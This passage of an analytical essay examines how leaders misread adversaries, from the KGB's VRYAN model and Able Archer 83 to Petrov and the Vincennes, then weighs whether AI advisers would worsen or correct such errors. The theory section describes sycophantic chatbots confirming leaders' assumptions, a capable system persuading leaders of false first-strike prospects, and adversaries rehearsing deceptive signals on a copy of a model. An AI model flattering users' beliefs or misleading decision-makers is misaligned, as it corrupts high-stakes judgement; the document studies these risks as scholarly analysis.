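Suppose an analyst believes that the chance of an American attack in any year is 1 per cent when the score is 60 and 20 per cent when it is 40. If bad harvests and a weak computer industry then lower the score from 60 to 40, the analyst's estimate rises twentyfold, although nobody in Washington has done or decided anything. The increase comes entirely from the analyst's two starting percentages, which the model cannot test. The score had almost no diagnosticity, in Heuer's terms, because it would have fallen just as far if the American government had never considered attacking.

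The premise also fit poorly with history. The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949 and kept a large nuclear lead through the 1950s, but it did not attack the Soviet Union in either period. The KGB's analysts could have answered that American leaders had changed, but that would have been a claim about particular people and their aims, which the analysts could not have settled using 40,000 weighted items on national strength.

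Mirror-imaging may explain why the premise seemed natural. Soviet military writers held that the side that struck first with massed nuclear weapons would gain an overwhelming advantage. In Soviet exercises, NATO attacked under cover of a large training manoeuvre, and the Soviet Union had itself used exercises as cover for sending troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. In 1984, American analysts suggested that Soviet leaders, if they really were afraid, might be projecting their own doctrine onto the United States.

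The model may well have been right about strength. In American computer simulations, which the Board thought resembled VRYAN, a Soviet Union hit by a surprise attack could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war plans required. The Board also suspected that a numerical measure appealed to the Politburo because almost all of its senior members had trained as engineers. A leader who knew that the model measured strength well could easily have trusted it on intent too, although its output on intent reflected only its builders' assumption.

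### From a score to a search for evidence

In *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), Fischer, a CIA historian, describes an early case in which a computer forecast may have alarmed leaders. In early 1981 the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate used a computer program to assess world trends and concluded that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. Fischer considers this a long-range forecast, but thinks the Politburo reacted as if the danger were imminent. His source for the program is a newspaper article, and he admits that nobody has established what set off the Soviet alert. Andropov, then head of the KGB, and the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, already feared American intentions more than their colleagues did. American ships and aircraft were also probing Soviet borders in operations meant to unsettle Moscow.

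In May 1981 Andropov told a closed meeting of KGB officers that their main task was to detect any American preparations for a nuclear strike. The worldwide search that followed is known as Operation RYaN, a name that drops the word for "surprise" from the acronym VRYAN. The search relied on people, while the VRYAN model was a computer program, but reports from KGB officers abroad went into the model's database.

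The KGB told its officers to watch for signs of an attack as varied as the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings, stocks in blood banks, and activity at slaughterhouses and post offices. From early 1983, stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. Some of the signs, such as activity at missile depots, could have revealed a real attack, but most of the others had many innocent causes.

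Officers in the KGB's London station did not believe that an attack was near, but they sent what they could find. When they reported a local blood donor campaign, headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. In March 1984 a junior officer heard a BBC item about cruise missiles and prompted an urgent cable to Moscow. KGB field reports did not normally identify their sources, so readers at headquarters could not easily tell a spy's information from a news story.

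The Board called this a self-reinforcing cycle, in which worried leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more worried. The number of alarming reports therefore rose with Moscow's demand for them, whatever the Americans were doing. Czechoslovak and East German intelligence were working on the same requirement, so their reports were not independent confirmation either. The errors in all these reports were correlated, and a computer that treated each report as separate evidence would have compounded them.

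In 1988 American intelligence agencies accepted reports that the model existed and thought its results might themselves have contributed to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters. Two years later, the Board still could not tell how much the model had influenced the Politburo.

The dates are also a reason for caution about how much the score contributed to Soviet fear. The score of 45 comes from 1984, and the Board does not give one for November 1983. By early 1985 the KGB had largely stopped taking the threat of surprise attack seriously. The Board attributes this partly to the fact that no attack had come and partly to the departure of the most suspicious leaders. It does not mention any recovery in Soviet strength. If the fear faded while the score stayed low, the score cannot have been the only cause of the fear.

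### How American analysts read the Soviet alarm

American intelligence agencies issued their first joint estimate of the war scare in May 1984, six months after Able Archer. They said they "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent war. They judged the talk of war to be propaganda, intended mainly to discredit American policy and turn Western publics against it. They repeated this judgement in August in nearly identical words.

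This was a reasonable hypothesis. Soviet leaders wanted to stop the new missiles and would have been glad to see Reagan lose the 1984 election. Analysts had also seen none of the general mobilisation they expected before any major war.

The Board mainly criticised the analysts for being too sure of their conclusions. The analysts admitted that they had inadequate information on the Soviet leaders' current thinking and had not been able to examine in detail how Moscow had assessed recent NATO exercises. Deep in the text, they conceded that the Soviet fear might be genuine, but their key judgement largely dismissed that possibility. They also found a separate, ordinary explanation for each odd event, and so never asked how likely it was that so many would occur together by chance.

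The analysts were confident partly because of things they had not seen. They had no information about the readiness of certain Soviet units and assumed that those units had not raised it. They also cited the absence of an alert across all Soviet forces without explaining that there had been none since the Second World War. If frightened Soviet leaders would have prepared quietly to avoid provoking the attack they feared, the lack of a general alert was weak evidence that they were calm.

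The Board warned that analysts who try to reach a single strong conclusion are likely to fall into mirror-imaging. Americans knew that they were not going to start a nuclear war and found it hard to believe that anyone in Moscow thought they might. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, told the Board that he had doubted the reports partly because he knew the idea of the United States starting such a war was preposterous. Acheson had reasoned the same way about China in 1950. The Board recommended weighing several explanations side by side. It also quoted a 1983 review of earlier intelligence failures, which had criticized an "addiction to single-outcome forecasting".

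One official, CIA director William Casey, did argue from costly signals. In June 1984 he sent Reagan a memorandum listing signs of Soviet preparation for war. The Soviet Union had stopped lending army trucks for the harvest, switched tractor factories to making tanks and kept soldiers in service longer. Casey pointed out that these steps were expensive and unpopular, and so harder to dismiss as bluster. Reagan called the events "really scary". But some officials responsible for the May estimate were upset that Casey had bypassed it, and the August estimate reaffirmed their view. This fits Yarhi-Milo's finding that people who already have a view of an adversary can discount even costly actions.

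The Board drew on evidence that the analysts of 1984 lacked, from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who had spied for Britain and defected in 1985, and from later sources. It accepted that an analyst in 1984 could reasonably have thought propaganda was the most likely explanation, though it believed this would have been a mistake.

### General Perroots's decision

During the exercise, General Leonard Perroots was in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe. When his command detected that Soviet air units had raised their readiness, he did not know why. He recommended that American forces not raise their own readiness, and they did not.

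The Board called this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision". Nobody had told Perroots that Soviet thinking about an American attack might have changed, and American intelligence did not learn the extent of the alert until two weeks after the exercise. The president's daily intelligence briefings did not mention the alert.

Perroots came to think that the danger had been serious. In the *End of Tour Report Addendum* (1989), a memorandum he wrote as he retired that January, he recalled that the exercise had seemed relatively benign beforehand. The National Security Archive, a research organisation that publishes declassified records, drew attention to the memorandum in *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021), which quotes Perroots asking what might have happened if American forces had begun to prepare as a precaution. According to the Archive, intercepted signals showed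 that the alert of the Soviet 4th Air Army, based in Poland, included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

Restraint was a good choice under most readings of the alert. If the Soviet units were frightened, it avoided frightening them further, and if they were posturing, it did little harm. It would have been a grave mistake only if they were about to attack. Better information about an adversary's forces does not always lead to a better reading of its intentions. A faster, more detailed report on the aircraft that didn't explain why they were on alert could have made an attack look more likely and a matching alert look prudent.

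*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) suggests that Perroots's decision may have ended the scare, but this is plausible only if there was a dangerous scare.

### The case that Soviet leaders were calm

The historian Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders never thought Able Archer concealed an attack and never considered striking first. He draws on East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records, and on interviews with former Soviet officials, most of which the Board did not have.

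He begins with the computer system, RYaN, which his documents describe in 1983 as a research project on using computers in intelligence analysis, housed in a KGB research institute and far from operational. Officials were still arguing over which warning signs to include and did not settle on a final list of 292 until 1986. About a month before Able Archer, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told East German colleagues that the "central and fundamental decisions" had not yet been made. Many of the intended users doubted it would ever work. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, thought it a waste of time. A senior Communist Party official remarked that American warning computers had mistaken geese for missiles, and he saw no reason to trust Soviet ones more.

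According to Miles, East German officers knew the outline of the exercise in advance and had studied similar ones for years. They wrote beforehand that its nuclear phase was for training and did not reflect NATO's view of the world situation. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign of preparations for war. The Soviet Politburo met on 15 November, four days after the exercise ended, and discussed domestic business. It had held an emergency meeting after the Korean airliner was shot down in September, so Miles reasons that it would have held another if it had feared a nuclear attack.

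Miles traces the story of a near-disaster largely to Gordievsky, who recalled an urgent telegram of 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases. Nobody has found the telegram. Miles thinks the most likely explanation is that KGB stations passed on rumours about the exercise, as their orders required, and Gordievsky misinterpreted them.

Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, finds Miles persuasive and warns other historians that American records can show what American officials thought Soviet leaders believed, but that those officials may have been wrong. The Board's account of the exercise also has weaknesses. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017), a reply to Jones, objects that the Board wrote of "live mobilization exercises" without researching the matter, because it had been told that some aircraft crews had practised handling nuclear warheads.

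Some Soviet documents also suggest that Moscow feared NATO might use an exercise to hide an attack. The National Security Archive (2018) published Andropov's speeches of 1981 and a statement that Ustinov made in *Pravda* on 19 November 1983, soon after the NATO exercise Able Archer 83. Ustinov complained that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to tell from real preparations for aggression, and a Soviet military journal repeated the point in February 1984. The KGB's instructions of February 1983 had also warned that NATO might hide an attack behind manoeuvres. Ustinov's public statement could have been propaganda, but this is less likely of the KGB's instructions, which were secret.

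Both sides cite some of the same witnesses. In July 1981 Andropov told the head of East German state security that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He thought it wanted enough superiority to win without fighting, and added, "Maybe I am wrong." Miles takes this as evidence that Andropov understood American caution, while the National Security Archive takes it as evidence that he thought an attack possible. Viktor Yesin, a general in the Soviet missile forces, said that commanders knew NATO was only holding an exercise, but also that his unit went on combat alert. Both statements can be true, because the alert may have been a precaution against an attack that commanders did not expect.

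Miles argues most convincingly for his most important claim, that the Politburo never came close to ordering an attack. Even the National Security Archive finds no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent. He is less convincing when he treats the alert as routine. He says that it ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached its nuclear stage, but the Board says that normal flights were suspended until 10 November. The retired officials who told interviewers that nobody had been afraid also had reputations to protect.

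The two accounts of the computer may describe different programs. The Board described a model, running since 1979, that compared national strength using 40,000 items. Miles's documents describe a system that was supposed to detect preparations for an attack from a few hundred warning signs. The KGB could have used the same name for both, with the first working and the second unfinished. Miles's documents are better evidence than the reports from unnamed sources on which the Board relied, because they date from the time and come from the intelligence services involved, but they do not rule out that the model of national strength existed too.

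### What would survive if Miles is right

If Miles is right on every point, no computer brought the world close to nuclear war in November 1983, and Perroots's restraint, though sensible, probably did not prevent a catastrophe. On his account, the 1984 American estimate, which the Board treated as a failure, was right that Soviet leaders had not expected an imminent attack.

Even if the estimate was right, the Board's criticism that it was too confident would largely stand, because the analysts knew little about how the Politburo reached decisions and had not studied its reaction to the exercise.

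The flaw in the VRYAN model would also remain whether or not anybody believed the results, because it lies in the design. A program that measures relative strength can predict an attack only if it includes an assumption about when the stronger side attacks. A modern system could contain a similar assumption in a form harder to find than a sentence about American superiority.

If Miles is right, the account of the reporting cycle would still be partly true. The KGB did order its stations to look for signs of attack, and Miles accepts that the stations had to pass on alarming material they themselves doubted. But the claim that these reports frightened the leadership into nearly starting a war would be wrong.

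Miles's account also suggests why a computer adviser might do little harm. Soviet-bloc officials distrusted the technology and had better evidence, including from Rainer Rupp, a spy inside NATO who could contradict it. But leaders who have found a system reliable in other work may be less sceptical, and few governments have a spy so well placed when a crisis begins.

### Cuba, 1962

On 19 September 1962 American intelligence agencies judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union would base nuclear missiles in Cuba. The first missiles were already on the island, and an American spy plane photographed them on 14 October. Analysts had relied partly on the mirror-imaging that Davis described and partly on precedent, because as far as they knew the Soviet Union had never stationed such missiles outside its own territory.

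John McCone, the CIA's director, disagreed. He concluded that the Soviet Union was installing so many anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba to protect something more valuable from American spy planes. He was right, although the anti-aircraft missiles could also have been meant to defend Cuba from invasion.

Sherman Kent, who headed the office responsible for the estimate, later defended it by arguing that Khrushchev had blundered and that analysts could not be expected to predict a blunder. Kent had a point, since improbable things sometimes happen, but Khrushchev had reasons that made sense to him, and the analysts had not worked them out. Precedent is a good guide to an adversary's behavior until its leader breaks with it, which is when a warning is most valuable. A human or AI adviser that learns how a government behaves from its past conduct is prone to miss such a break.

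### Petrov, 1983

On 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, the Soviet satellite warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The warning gave Soviet leaders at most 25 minutes to respond. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false, and the General Staff accepted his judgement at once. Petrov later said that the system had shown only five missiles, and that he did not think the United States would begin a nuclear war with so few.

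Stanislav Petrov used a belief about American intentions to judge a machine's report about American missiles. Suppose the satellites would detect any real attack but also gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000. An officer who put the chance of an attack on a given night at one in 100,000 should conclude that an alarm had about a 1 per cent chance of being real. An officer who put the chance at one in 100 should conclude that the same alarm had a 91 per cent chance of being real.

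A model like VRYAN could be dangerous without ever recommending an attack, because raising expectations of war over several months could make officers and leaders more likely to believe a false alarm. Miles argues that the General Staff's quick agreement with Petrov shows that it did not expect an attack. Torigian notes that the details remain controversial, but suggests that the Petrov incident may be more informative about stability in a crisis than Able Archer.

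Petrov's reasoning was sound, but it could have been wrong. Soviet planners also feared a small strike aimed at killing their leaders before they could respond, and such an attack might have looked much like what he saw on his screen.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew had received warnings of a possible Iranian attack around the 4 July holiday.

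The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members told the captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that one operator had associated the airliner with a military code, probably picked up from another aircraft. It concluded that stress had played a part, and that the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

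The crew had accurate information and minutes in which to use it, but they misread it because they expected an attack. This was not automation bias, since they did not defer to a mistaken machine. The display made their error harder to correct because the large screens did not show altitude, and the crew had to compare successive figures on a smaller readout to see that the aircraft was climbing. An accurate system helps only if people under pressure can read it correctly, and they are most likely to misread it when it contradicts what they already believe about the other side.

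In both incidents, beliefs about intent influenced people more than the machine's report did. This kept Petrov from accepting a false report, but it led the crew to miss a correct one. Always trusting the system would therefore have failed in one of the incidents, and so would always trusting the person.

### Few cases and closed archives

Historians know about these episodes, and about Heuer's examples of mirror-imaging, because something went badly wrong or seemed to come close to it. Such cases therefore cannot show how often people misread an adversary, or whether computers make them do it more often. No one can know how the autumn of 1983 would have gone without the KGB's model, either.

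Miles points out that cases of this kind are so few that reinterpreting one can change the general conclusions drawn from them. Before his article appeared, many political scientists used Able Archer as evidence for theories of deterrence and crisis behaviour. If the exercise frightened nobody in the Politburo, those theories have lost one of their best-known examples.

The records that might settle the matter are still unavailable. The American government has blacked out much of what the Board wrote about the Soviet alert, and Britain has kept its review of the exercise secret. The State Department has published a transcription of Perroots's memorandum, but the National Security Archive reports that the CIA refused to release the original and that a US appeals court upheld the refusal in 2024. The KGB's archives, which might show what scores the model produced in 1983 and who read them,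 have never been generally open to scholars.

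## Theoretical arguments that AI advice would worsen or correct misperception

There are few recorded cases of leaders taking a computer's advice on an adversary's intentions, so much of the debate rests on theory. Political scientists, military officers and computer scientists have described at least six ways AI advice could mislead a leader. Others think the same software could correct mistakes that people make on their own. Both sides rely on assumptions that may be true of only some governments.

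### Assumptions that come back as findings

VRYAN's builders assumed that a much stronger United States might attack, and the KGB then treated the program's output as a warning about American intentions. Srivatsan (2026), a retired Indian naval officer, argues in *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* that modern military AI encourages the same mistake. The paper's premise is that planners build their existing beliefs into a system, such as the belief that an adversary's past behaviour predicts its future aims, and that the system treats them as settled. Its training data come from records that reflect the same beliefs. The system can still generate unlikely scenarios, but these get low confidence scores and end up in annexes that never reach decision-makers. Commanders in a hurry accept whatever fits their doctrine, because they have to justify only departures from it. Srivatsan concludes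 that they become more certain of their view without learning anything about the adversary.

The conclusion follows only where the planners' beliefs affect the output more than the reports do, and planners can partly check this. Suppose they tell a model that the adversary always backs down under pressure, and the model predicts that the adversary will give in to a blockade. They can then reverse the instruction and keep the reports the same. If the prediction reverses too, it came from their instruction. If it doesn't, it came from the reports or the training data. An assumption in the training data is harder to find because nobody may have written it down.

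Srivatsan's main evidence is the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Iran's conduct from 2015 to 2024 suggested that it would fight through proxies and avoid direct economic warfare, but in 2026 it effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz and struck energy plants in the Gulf. Srivatsan says that planning software had generated such scenarios and ranked them low. This is his own interpretation of the war, and he does not compare the software's ranking with what the planners would have concluded without AI. American analysts relied on precedent in the same way over Cuba in 1962.

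Leaders can also introduce assumptions themselves when they talk to an AI adviser. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, sees a real risk that AI will repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis". *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how this could happen even to a careful thinker. A user states a hypothesis, and the chatbot chooses examples that fit it rather than examples that are typical of the world. The user mistakes these examples for new evidence and grows more confident with each one.

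A chatbot asked for historical parallels could make a leader overconfident by supplying cases it would have found whatever the adversary intended. Suppose a president thinks it 60 per cent likely that an adversary is bluffing, and the chatbot offers three mobilisations that ended peacefully. If the president takes each parallel to be twice as likely to turn up when the adversary is bluffing as when it is not, the estimate rises to 92 per cent, although the parallels give no reason to change it.

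Warning leaders that an AI adviser might be sycophantic may not stop it from reinforcing their misperceptions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who followed the rules of probability perfectly. Some still became sure of falsehoods, even when the chatbot stuck to facts and the users knew that it might be sycophantic. A leader can also consult people who disagree, which should slow the drift toward false certainty if the leader listens to them.

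### One set of reports, counted three times

Suppose a leader puts the chance of attack at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. Reports then arrive that are three times as likely if the adversary is planning an attack as if it is not. The odds become 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. An AI system analyses the same reports and also finds that they favour an attack by three to one. If the leader counts this as fresh evidence, the odds become 9 to 9, or 50 per cent. If a second AI system produces the same result and the leader counts that too, the odds become 27 to 9, or 75 per cent. The right answer is still 25 per cent, because both systems analysed reports the leader had already taken into account.

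Over many crises with reports like these, a quarter would end in attack. A leader who put the chance of attack at 25 per cent each time would have an average Brier score of about 0.19 (lower is better). The score would be 0.25 for a leader who said 50 per cent and 0.44 for one who said 75 per cent.

Double counting can also make a leader too confident of peace. If the reports favour peace by three to one, the estimate should fall from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent, but counting them three times lowers it to 0.4 per cent. This error would have worsened the mistaken reassurance of 1962 or 1973.

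A second reading can still help by catching an analyst's mistake or drawing on reports the analyst never saw. If the AI has also found new evidence that favours an attack by 1.5 to one, the correct estimate of the chance of attack rises to 33 per cent. But a leader who treats the AI's whole assessment as new evidence will raise the estimate to 60 per cent.

Psychologists and economists call this error *correlation neglect*. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model a person and an AI who each hold some number of clues. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the person ignores the overlap and trusts the AI fully, their formula implies that advice makes yes-or-no judgements less accurate whenever

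A / H < 2 × overlap − 1,

where A and H are the numbers of clues that the AI and the person hold. An analyst with 20 clues would do better without an AI that has ten, nine of which the analyst has already seen, because 0.5 is less than 0.8. The advice does harm because it gives the nine shared clues too much weight against the analyst's other eleven.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), which presents an earlier version of the theory, shows how the effect of AI advice depends on the overlap between the AI's information and the person's. When overlap is low, advice helps even a person who double-counts the shared information. At intermediate levels, a weak AI does harm and a strong one helps. When overlap is high, it is always best to let either the person or the AI judge alone. The paper also shows that an AI that becomes more capable by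 drawing more clues at random from the same pool will, on average, have the same overlap with the person. In a crisis, analysts and software may depend on the same few cables and photographs, so buying a more powerful model would not solve the problem, though using one with access to different sources might.

Distrust of the AI offsets some of the error from double-counting. Kong and colleagues analysed an experiment in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with an AI's help, and estimated that they gave its information little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. A leader who gave the duplicate reading that much weight would move from 25 per cent to about 31 per cent instead of 50. But the AI raised accuracy by 21 percentage points in that experiment, and its information had fairly little overlap with what the participants already knew, so the results are weak evidence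 of how badly people double-count when the overlap is large.

### Fluent answers and exact numbers

People decide how much to trust advice partly by how it sounds. A hesitant analyst reveals that the evidence is weak, but a language model can write equally smooth prose from three good sources or one bad one. If leaders rely on fluency, they will trust weak evidence too much. Erskine and Miller add that users may mistake a model's output for reasoned deliberation, when the software is predicting which words are likely to come next.

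A chatbot's citations help less than they seem to. Bryson (2026) points out in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* that the sources a chatbot lists may not be the data that produced its answer. Readers can still check whether those sources support the answer, but only if someone has time.

Exact numbers raise a similar difficulty, because a leader who sees "60 per cent" cannot tell how much evidence supports it. The estimate might rest on three of five past crises or on 300 of 500. If the next five crises all turn out the other way, the first estimate should fall to 30 per cent and the second only to 59.

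Human advisers also hide how little evidence they have, as the officials in Friedman's study did when they called false statements "almost certain". If an adviser gives a number, someone can check its accuracy afterwards, which is hard to do with a phrase. The danger is in giving the number without showing how much evidence supports it, and software could display both.

Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, expects the problem to grow as AI improves. A more capable system would make fewer routine errors but could mislead more convincingly, for instance by persuading leaders that an enemy's nuclear forces are more vulnerable to a first strike than they are. If a crude system is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and its users catch 15 of the errors, five go uncaught. A better system that is wrong in only five cases also leaves five uncaught if its users have stopped checking. By this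 count, improvement makes matters worse only if the share of errors that users miss rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls.

### Advisers who share a model

The more independently three ministries reach the same conclusion, the more their agreement supports it. If each is wrong 30 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together in 2.7 per cent of cases, but this rises to 30 per cent if they all pass on the answer of a single model with the same error rate.

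Advisers that share a model would also disagree less often. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) builds on the eighteenth-century result that a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, provided they are independent and each right more often than not. In its simulation, 14 advisers were each right 70 per cent of the time. When their errors were independent, at least two advisers took each side on about 95 per cent of questions. That figure fell to 82.5 per cent when the correlation between their errors was 0.2, and to 63 per cent when it was 0.5. Leaders would therefore see fewer splits among their advisers, which are a sign that a question is hard. The simulation assumes these correlations and does not measure them in real AI systems.

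Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that such an "algorithmic monoculture" would remove the variety of thinking that armed forces need to notice deception and surprise. However, human advisers were never fully independent. In 1973, American and Israeli intelligence held the same false premise about Egypt's air force, even though they used no common software. A shared model would make misperception worse only if it made advisers think more alike than shared briefings and training already do, which depends partly on how uniform the models' answers are.

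### Less time for doubt

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. The argument about speed assumes that faster analysis leads to faster decisions, which depends on who sets the deadline. It also assumes that hurried leaders doubt less, and Rathbun and colleagues' experiment gives this some support.

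A missile's flight time sets a fixed deadline. If leaders had 25 minutes, as in Petrov's case, and analysts needed 15 of them to assess the warning, software that did the work in 5 would leave 20 minutes to think instead of 10. In a weeks-long blockade, the deadline depends on what each government expects the other to do. Neither gains any time to think if both use quicker analysis to move sooner.

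After their Taiwan workshop, Chivvis and Kavanagh thought AI might slow decisions down, because it produces more material to weigh and officials have to check whether videos and messages are genuine. They feared that a government could lose the initiative as a result, although delay also gives leaders a chance to question their assumptions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes speed as a possible weakness, because leaders in a crisis often need to slow events until tempers cool.

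### Signals planted for the software

To deceive any adviser, an adversary must know or guess which signs the adviser relies on and be able to fake or hide them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate the most advanced AI systems, and that such systems may miss things people grasp intuitively.

AI trained on past crises could underestimate the risk of attack if an adversary learns to hide the warning signs. Suppose a burst of coded radio traffic has come before 60 per cent of planned attacks and has appeared in 20 per cent of other crises. Radio silence should then lower an initial 10 per cent estimate of the chance of attack to about 5 per cent. If the adversary learns this and keeps its radios quiet before half of the attacks that such traffic would otherwise have preceded, silence should lower the estimate only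 to about 9 per cent. Software trained on the old crises would still estimate 5 per cent. The frequencies may also shift without deception. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) calls the difference between peacetime and crisis data a key challenge for AI in nuclear decisions.

People are also easy to deceive, as Egypt showed with Israel in 1973, but software could be easier. An adversary that obtains a similar model can test thousands of false signals on it before the crisis, whereas it cannot rehearse on a foreign cabinet. If every ministry uses that model, one successful deception would mislead them all. But software that compares many unrelated sources would force the adversary to keep a lie consistent across all of them. Costly signals are harder to fake, whether a person or a model is assessing them. A government can easily forge a message about mobilization, but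 withdrawing army trucks from the harvest to make it look real would hurt the harvest.

A planted signal may also sway the public even when the leader recognizes it as fake. Chivvis and Kavanagh's scenario included a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president. They thought public anger could make it hard for American leaders to show restraint even after the video was exposed.

### When each side reacts to the other's software

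Johnson's *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* uses "synthetic foresight" to mean AI simulations of an adversary's intentions and of how a crisis might escalate. Such a simulation can help bring about what it predicts. Suppose one government's software warns of an attack, and the government puts its forces on alert. The rival's software classifies the alert as a threat, so the rival alerts its own forces. The first government's software then classifies this response as further evidence of a planned attack.

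The mistake resembles double counting, because the first government is partly observing the effect of its own move. Suppose an unprovoked rival goes on alert in 60 per cent of cases when it is planning an attack and in 20 per cent when it is not. Its alert would raise the estimated chance that it is planning an attack from 25 per cent to 50 per cent. But once the first government has gone on alert, the rival will probably do the same out of fear, say in 90 per cent of cases if it is planning an attack and 80 per cent if it is not. Its alert should then raise the estimate only from 25 per cent to 27 per cent.

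In Jervis's spiral model, two states each mistake the other's defensive measures for threats and respond with more of their own, which can happen without computers. AI makes the spiral worse only if it speeds up the exchange or hides a government's own part in provoking its rival. A decision like Perroots's in 1983 not to match the Soviet alert could break such a spiral, and an official could make the same decision after receiving an AI warning. Software could also help by predicting how a frightened rival would respond to a proposed alert before anyone orders it.

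An adversary's intentions are also harder to read when it is unclear who is making its decisions. In one variant of the Taiwan scenario, Chivvis and Kavanagh had China remove people from part of its chain of decision, perhaps to show that it was committed to escalating. The experts struggled to say whether a Chinese move expressed anyone's intention. Chivvis and Kavanagh also cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, in which participants were more willing to retaliate for an accidental killing of Americans when the adversary's weapon used AI than when only a human operator was involved. That reaction would contribute to escalation even if both sides' software worked perfectly.

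### How AI advice could correct a misreading

The case for AI advice is that leaders often misread adversaries because they consider too few explanations, while software can easily track many and test each against every new report. A system that kept Soviet fear as a possible explanation in 1984 might have led American analysts to consider the odd Soviet actions together instead of one by one.

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay argues that AI's value lies in mapping many possible paths a war could take and exposing the assumptions behind each. He thinks policymakers are wrong to ask whether it can predict how a war will end. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, also wants the American military to use language models to understand how crises escalate, while keeping people in charge of launch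 decisions.

Keay's own method shows how hard it is to keep assumptions out of a simulation's results. He provides a model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, then runs it hundreds of times. The model tends to be the first to use nuclear weapons when it faces defeat in a region, well before its country's survival is at stake. He reports that human exercises and political-military analysis corroborated this result. But he had also used such exercises and analysis to design the simulations, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

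Software can also draw on more historical cases than any human adviser. Leaders tend to rely on one vivid precedent, such as Munich, while a system could report how often comparable mobilisations ended in war. This would give leaders a better starting estimate if the historical record were representative, but historians write more about crises that became wars than about those that ended peacefully. If a database contains every mobilisation that ended in war but only half of those that ended peacefully, a true rate of 10 per cent will appear to be about 18 per cent.

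A third claim is that AI could argue the adversary's side. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, a press summary of a journal article, says AI's unemotional view could help leaders untangle an adversary's motives, but also stresses that AI cannot feel fear or trust. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* treats reading intentions as a task that calls for human empathy. However, AI may be able to recognise an adversary's fear without feeling it. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a model playing one side of a simulated nuclear crisis wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike. Even an accurate account of the adversary's fears might not calm a leader, since Kertzer, Brutger and Quek found that taking the other side's perspective often made people favour escalation.

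Finally, human advisers who remember that Carter settled on the Iran rescue mission in Vance's absence may keep quiet to protect their careers. Software has no career to protect, so it can repeat an unwelcome objection every day. But leaders can switch it off or instruct it to stop objecting, and its developers may have their own reasons to please the customer. Chivvis and Kavanagh add that the best-funded departments are likely to build the best systems. In the United States, that could mean an AI adviser with the Defense Department's assumptions built in, which would give that department more influence over the discussion.

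### Observations that could separate the two cases

AI advice is most likely to mislead when it rests on reports the leader has already seen, when the leader mistakes it for independent confirmation, and when every adviser uses the same model. It is most likely to help when it adds sources or explanations the advisers lacked and the leader is willing to hear them. Johnson (2026) argues in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* that flexible leaders who think in probabilities will treat the same advice very differently from leaders committed to a doctrine. If he is right, whether a system improves or damages a president's judgement could also depend on that president's habits of mind.

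Based on Kong and colleagues' model, researchers could test directly for double counting by giving the same officials advice from two systems of similar accuracy, one that has read only the officials' own file and one that has read different material. Officials who understand the overlap should change their estimates much more in response to the second system. If they respond equally to both, they are counting the evidence in their own file twice.

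A wider test would compare the judgments of groups of officials with and without AI advice, before and after they discuss an invented crisis. If the pessimists are right, the advised groups' judgments will become more certain and more alike, but their Brier scores will not improve. If the optimists are right, the advised groups will consider more explanations, change their minds more often when they started out wrong, and improve their scores.

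Researchers would need to report results for familiar and unprecedented crises separately. Suppose AI advice improves a leader's Brier score by 0.02 in each of 95 familiar crises and worsens it by 0.30 in each of five where the adversary does something new. The average score over all 100 would still improve slightly, even though the advice badly misled the leader in the five crises where a good warning would have been most useful.

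## Crisis simulations in which language models read an opponent

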